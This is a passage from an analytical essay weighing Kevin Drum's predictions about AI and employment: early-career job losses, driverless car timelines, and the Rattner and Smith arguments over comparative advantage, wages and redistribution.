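The best evidence for the order of job losses Drum predicted in 2023 comes from workers at the start of their careers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or help with, and followed employment by age. Employment fell for workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations, such as software development. Exposure made little difference among older workers.

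A bad year for technology firms could produce the same pattern, so the researchers compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm at the same time, which would cancel out a slump affecting the whole firm. In an update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), they put the relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs at about 16 percent by October 2025, up from 13 percent in July. They found no strong evidence that interest rates were responsible. After accounting for a broad set of other factors, they found that the decline started in 2024, not right after ChatGPT's release. That makes more sense than an instant effect, given how limited the first version was.

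By contrast, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. Both results could be true. US surveys generally classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Employers can hire far fewer beginners before the drop shows up in that kind of data.

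If the Stanford result holds up, Drum was right that AI would affect office work early but wrong that whole occupations would go. Employers seem to have kept their experienced workers and hired fewer new ones. A 16 percent relative fall in employment among the youngest workers is serious for them, but it is far from leaving an occupation almost out of business.

The economy as a whole shows even less effect from AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations changed only marginally faster after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. US unemployment was still below 5 percent at the end of 2025, so the headline of Drum's July 2017 post was wrong. The text of the post said "about ten years," which would run to about 2027.

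Some people with much more inside knowledge have since made similar forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in spring 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, as Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports. The five years end in 2030. The Carnegie Endowment sorts the credible views into three loose groups, and even "the alarmed" expect AI to take roughly the next decade to replace a large portion of white-collar labor. Drum's forecast of a few years for lawyers was faster.

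### Driverless cars

Drum made more dated forecasts about driverless cars than about anything else, and they got worse as he became more confident. In January 2016 he guessed that a car that needed only a destination from its passenger and did all the driving itself was seven or eight years away, though he said readers might think five, ten or fifteen (Drum 2016).

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, had announced that it would open a commercial service within two months, and by November 2018 Drum was "willing to put my money on the table". He trusted Waymo because it didn't make endless promises it couldn't keep. In a postscript to his Mother Jones post (2018), he moved his forecast for when ordinary customers could buy or lease a driverless car from 2025 to 2022.

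In August 2023 California regulators voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise sell rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. Drum wrote on Jabberwocking that driverless cars were already here, and that his "longtime prediction of 2025" for the complete version was probably close. A reader found the 2018 postscript and calculated that driverless cars for the masses had been four years away in 2018 and were still two years away in 2023, so maybe by 2026 they would be one year away.

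Drum argued in 2023 that highways are easy for driverless cars compared with city streets, which left only parking lots, drive-throughs, dirt roads and the like to solve. Readers from colder places brought up snow. When it piles up, drivers merge into a single lane down the middle of the road, regardless of the painted lines. One reader imagined a car that followed the official markings and ended up "perched halfway up a wall of snow".

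Cruise gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, but Waymo kept going. In 2025 it was operating in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and in Atlanta and Austin with Uber, according to New Geography's *Do Driverless Cars Hallucinate Electric Sheep?* By June 2026, after at least $100 billion of investment, robotaxis were a reality "in a handful of American cities", according to Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026). Waymo's own data showed its cars crashing far less than human drivers, though they had recently had trouble with school buses and flooded roads.

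The casual guess of 2016 turned out to be fairly accurate. Seven or eight years later, someone in San Francisco could tell a car where to go and sit back. Both dates for buying such a car were wrong, because at the end of 2025 no ordinary customer could buy one that would drive itself anywhere without supervision.

Drivers have kept their jobs longer than Drum expected in any of these posts. His October 2017 essay described a truck that carried 2,000 cases of Budweiser 120 miles across Colorado with nobody at the wheel, and he thought the technology would reach full production "within a few years" and put millions of truckers out of work. Eight years later, New Geography's example of driverless trucking was Aurora, a company that was testing trucks between Dallas and Houston. If highway driving were as easy as Drum thought, truckers' jobs should have been at risk before taxi drivers' jobs.

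## Whether new jobs would replace the old ones

People who lose one kind of job have usually found another, so even knowing exactly which jobs AI will take wouldn't show that mass unemployment is coming. Drum thought this pattern would eventually end. He argued this against Steven Rattner in July 2023 and against Noah Smith in March 2024. Rattner relied on history, while Smith relied on an economic principle that applies even if machines are better than people at everything.

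### The argument from history

*Full speed ahead on artificial intelligence* (Rattner 2023), an essay first published in the New York Times, begins with English textile workers who dragged mechanical looms into the street and burned them in 1675. In the early 1960s, Life magazine warned that automation would make jobs scarce, but the United States added 20.2 million jobs over the next decade. When Rattner started in finance in the 1980s, analysts penciled numbers onto large sheets of paper and a secretarial pool typed them up. Computers replaced this work, and employment in finance boomed.

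He explained the pattern by saying that when workers produce more, wages rise and goods get cheaper, so people can buy more, and firms hire more workers to increase production. Much of the hiring is for work that didn't exist before. Rattner cited a study co-authored by the economist David Autor, which found that about 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that hadn't existed in 1940. Autor (2024) gives oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers as examples of very well-paid jobs that didn't exist until some innovation created a need for them. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, likewise finds that productivity growth has not historically coincided with higher unemployment.

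Drum answered in *Please God, no more about the Luddites* that there had been only one real Industrial Revolution, and nobody can generalize from a sample of one. He added that it had mostly replaced muscle, leaving people to run the machines, while AI would replace brains as well.

Drum's complaint about sample size depends on how you count the cases. Rattner could count the loom, the telephone exchange and the spreadsheet separately, and a reader called Aleks311 noticed that Drum was grouping together everything from James Watt to the internet. But more cases wouldn't strengthen Rattner's argument much, because in each one the machine took over only part of the work, which makes them poor evidence about a machine that could do all of it.

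Drum was also too generous to his opponent when he said that the Industrial Revolution "turned out fine". Several readers objected that this took generations. One of them, Murc, described a Manchester mill worker in 1800 whose son, grandson and great-grandson could all expect to die early from overwork. Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* quotes The Economist on the economic historian Greg Clark's finding that an English construction worker earned the same real wages in 1800 as in 1230. Most of that period came before factories, so the finding is better evidence that wages can stay flat for a very long time than that machinery held them down. Even if new jobs eventually appear, they may come too late for someone who loses a job at 45.

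### What follows by definition

Drum's main argument didn't rest on history at all. He thought the conclusion followed from what "true AI" means. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. True AI can do anything a human brain can do.
2. Any new job will consist of things a human brain can do.
3. So true AI will be able to do any new job.
4. It will do the job better and more cheaply than a person.
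5. Employers will choose whatever does the job better and more cheaply.
6. So there will be virtually no work left for people.

The reader jdubs thought Drum was assuming his conclusion, because if you assume that AI will be better at every job, of course people won't be better at any. This is partly unfair, since Drum was saying what would happen if true AI came, and he didn't have to prove that it was coming. He added in a footnote that anyone who thinks true AI is impossible is having "a whole different argument".

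But jdubs had a point about cost. Drum wrote that AI would do new jobs better and more cheaply "by definition again", though his definition covers only what AI can do, not what it costs. A machine could match a human brain at everything and need a small power station to do it. Under the later post *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, the reader Scott_F imagined a business choosing between a robot that costs $500,000 a year and ten people at $15 an hour. Ten full-time workers at that wage cost about $300,000 a year, so the business would hire the people unless the robot's price fell below that.

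The definition also leaves out manual work, such as a janitor's, and jobs in which customers are paying for a human being. People still watch chess grandmasters, even though a program can beat any of them. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists entertainment, professional sports and companionship as work that may survive for this reason. But the essay also compares such workers to horses, which people still keep largely for entertainment, in far smaller numbers than before the car.

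Drum and Rattner were to some extent talking about different technologies. Rattner's best guess was that AI would raise productivity growth slightly, though not back to the 2.8 percent a year of 1920 to 1970. If that is all AI does, plenty of work will remain that only people can do, and history is a reasonable guide. With true AI, the last step of Rattner's argument fails. Firms will still produce more when people buy more, but they will have to hire people only if that is the cheapest way to increase production.

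### Smith's argument from comparative advantage

Smith's case was harder for Drum to answer because Smith accepted that AI might someday be better than people at every conceivable task. Smith still thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people would have good jobs.

Smith asks readers to imagine a venture capitalist named Marc who types faster than his secretary. Marc is better at both jobs, but he still employs the secretary because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals. Smith thought AI would be in Marc's position because the world's computing power, however large, is finite at any given moment.

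In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment gives up $1,000, so it makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which together produce $2,200.

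The example only works if there is more $2,000 engineering to do. If compute became so plentiful that its next best use was worth only $500, the AI would take the appointment too. A commenter had told Smith that he didn't understand how cheap compute would get. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of whatever AI does best. He told his critics that they couldn't defeat the argument by naming ever bigger numbers.

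On Jabberwocking, Drum called this a clever argument and explained it with a hypothetical alien invasion. If aliens came to kill us all, it would make sense to use all our compute to fight them. Robots might be better farmers than we are, but we would grow our own food if that freed more robots to fight. Drum conceded that this would be true no matter how much compute there was.

Drum expected compute to grow until a fraction of a percent of it could do every human task. Given the frictions and adjustments in a real economy, he thought it unlikely that everyone would keep working so that the last 0.01 percent of compute could go to something slightly better. He thought even a 1 percent improvement in GDP "wouldn't cut it", and that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that people would vote themselves into lives of drudgery because of a free-market theory.

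### What the work would pay

Neither man's argument, as it stands, settles what the surviving jobs would pay. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose there are two products, legal briefs and cooked meals, and that an hour of compute and an hour of a person's time can produce the following:

| | Briefs | or meals | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, one hour of compute | 100 | 50 | 2 briefs |
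| Person, one hour | 1 | 5 | 0.2 briefs |

The AI is a hundred times better than the person at writing briefs and ten times better at cooking. In the time the AI takes to cook five meals, it could write ten briefs, while the person could write only one in the time they take to cook the same meals. So the person should cook, which gives the world the same five meals and nine more briefs. Smith is correct about this, and building a million times more compute doesn't change it as long as somebody still wants the extra briefs.

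A restaurant can hire the person for an hour or rent a tenth of an hour of compute to cook the same five meals. Leaving aside ingredients and equipment, it will never pay the person more than that compute costs. The person can therefore earn at most $20 an hour if compute costs $200 an hour, and at most 20 cents if it costs $2, even though the person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

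A wage of 20 cents an hour doesn't necessarily mean poverty, because cheap compute makes other things cheap too. Having the AI cook a meal now costs 4 cents instead of $4, so an hour's pay still covers the cooking of five meals. But the lower wage buys much less of anything whose price hasn't fallen. Rent of $1,000 a month takes 50 hours of work at $20 an hour but 5,000 hours at 20 cents, and a month has only about 730 hours.

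So even if Smith is right that people will always have something useful to do, it may not pay enough to live on. Drum's point about abundant compute doesn't refute comparative advantage, but it is a serious objection to Smith's hope of high pay. Abundant compute could also bring back ordinary unemployment. If the minimum wage were $10 an hour, restaurants in the example would have no reason to hire a cook once compute cost less than $100 an hour.

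Combining Drum's and Smith's numbers gives a rough limit on wages. If 0.01 percent of the world's compute could do every human job, employers would have no reason to pay all workers together more than that compute costs. Smith imagined a society with an income of $10 million per person. Even if all of that income went to the owners of compute, 0.01 percent of it would be $1,000 per person per year. The limit is very sensitive to the percentage, which Drum meant only as an illustration. At 1 percent it would be $100,000, a good income for the doctors and hairdressers in Smith's example.

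More recent writing has mostly moved to the question of pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Smith himself discusses *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a formal model by the economists Korinek and Suh. In their model, machines take over one task after another, and people move into the tasks that remain. Those tasks can pay very well, because the machines' output is worth little until somebody does the part that machines can't. Once machines can do the last task too, people are no longer essential and are a poor substitute for machines, so wages suddenly fall a long way, though not to zero.

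If the model is right, healthy wages and employment today are weak evidence against Drum. His lake similarly looked nearly empty until shortly before it was full. But it is only a model, and as Smith notes, whether the outcome is good or bad depends on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do.

### Horses and energy

Cars replaced horses even though horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, because the urban land for their stables and the labor of looking after them had become more valuable for other purposes. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, applies the same reasoning to people. If the resources that keep a worker alive could produce more labor when spent on AI, the worker has a comparative advantage "only in theory".

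Smith took this seriously in his original post. Both AI and people need energy, and he thought the owners of AI might bid up its price until others couldn't afford fuel or even food. He had two reasons for optimism. Energy isn't the only limit on compute, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, and he thought governments would probably step in before people starved.

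When he reposted the essay in 2026, he put more weight on the second. He stressed that he had only said good jobs were *possible*, and that this required some limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. He now favored laws to keep data centers from taking too much energy and land. This position is much closer to Drum's than the title *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* suggests, because it makes people's livelihoods depend partly on legislation.

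Drum's own appeal to politics is incomplete. He doubted that people would go on working for the sake of a slightly larger GDP, but people almost always take jobs for the money. Someone with no other income would cook for 20 cents an hour if that were the best offer. People can turn down drudgery only if they have something else to live on, so Drum was in effect assuming that society had already found another way to pay them. If it had, the people who stopped working would be more like retirees than like the unemployed.

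### Bans, pay and regulation

Drum mentioned two possible responses in the Luddites post. Governments could flatly ban robot labor "in a wide range of situations", or society would need "a huge rethink of how we compensate people" once hourly work was gone. He also raised the possibility of riots, with workers setting fire to robots instead of looms. He did not explain how a ban or a new system of pay would work. In spring 2024 he wrote that "we remain woefully unprepared".

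In the restaurant example, a ban on robot cooks would remove the 20-cent ceiling on a cook's hourly pay. A cook could earn $20 an hour again if customers paid $4 for cooking that a machine would do for 4 cents. The customers would be supporting the cook, much as taxpayers would under a system of direct payments, except that the cook would have to work all day for the money. Direct payments seem better unless people value the work itself.

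Measures such as a universal income may be hard to enact. In the comments on Drum's reply to Smith, one reader asked why the rich would pay for a universal income once they no longer needed anyone's labor. Another asked why everyone else would let "rich and powerful" remain a meaningful concept.

Rattner also wanted redistribution. By his figures, output per hour had risen 84 percent since 1990 but average real hourly pay only 56 percent, so the first step in his own argument, from higher productivity to higher pay, was already only partly holding. EPI blames workers' loss of bargaining power on weaker unions, the eroded minimum wage and changes in economic policy, and wants to restore that power. That makes sense while employers need workers. But in the future Drum predicted, employers could replace strikers for 20 cents an hour, so strikes would be no threat and people would have to rely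 on their votes.

Drum had little faith in regulating AI itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that AI was dangerous and needed regulation, and then released a brief proposing special treatment only for superintelligence. In *Should AI be regulated?* on Jabberwocking, Drum called this disingenuous. At the time he thought superintelligence was "the better part of 20 years" away, so the plan would leave everything OpenAI was selling unregulated. He didn't say Altman was wrong, though, because he doubted that AI would ever move slowly enough, or be defined well enough, to regulate effectively.

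The post is about licenses and audits, and it doesn't discuss human extinction or a pause in AI development. A reader, royko, brought up a pause and called the idea silly because nobody would stop developing something so lucrative. Drum's doubts about definitions would also apply to his own suggestion to ban robot labor, because somebody would have to decide whether a self-checkout machine is a robot.
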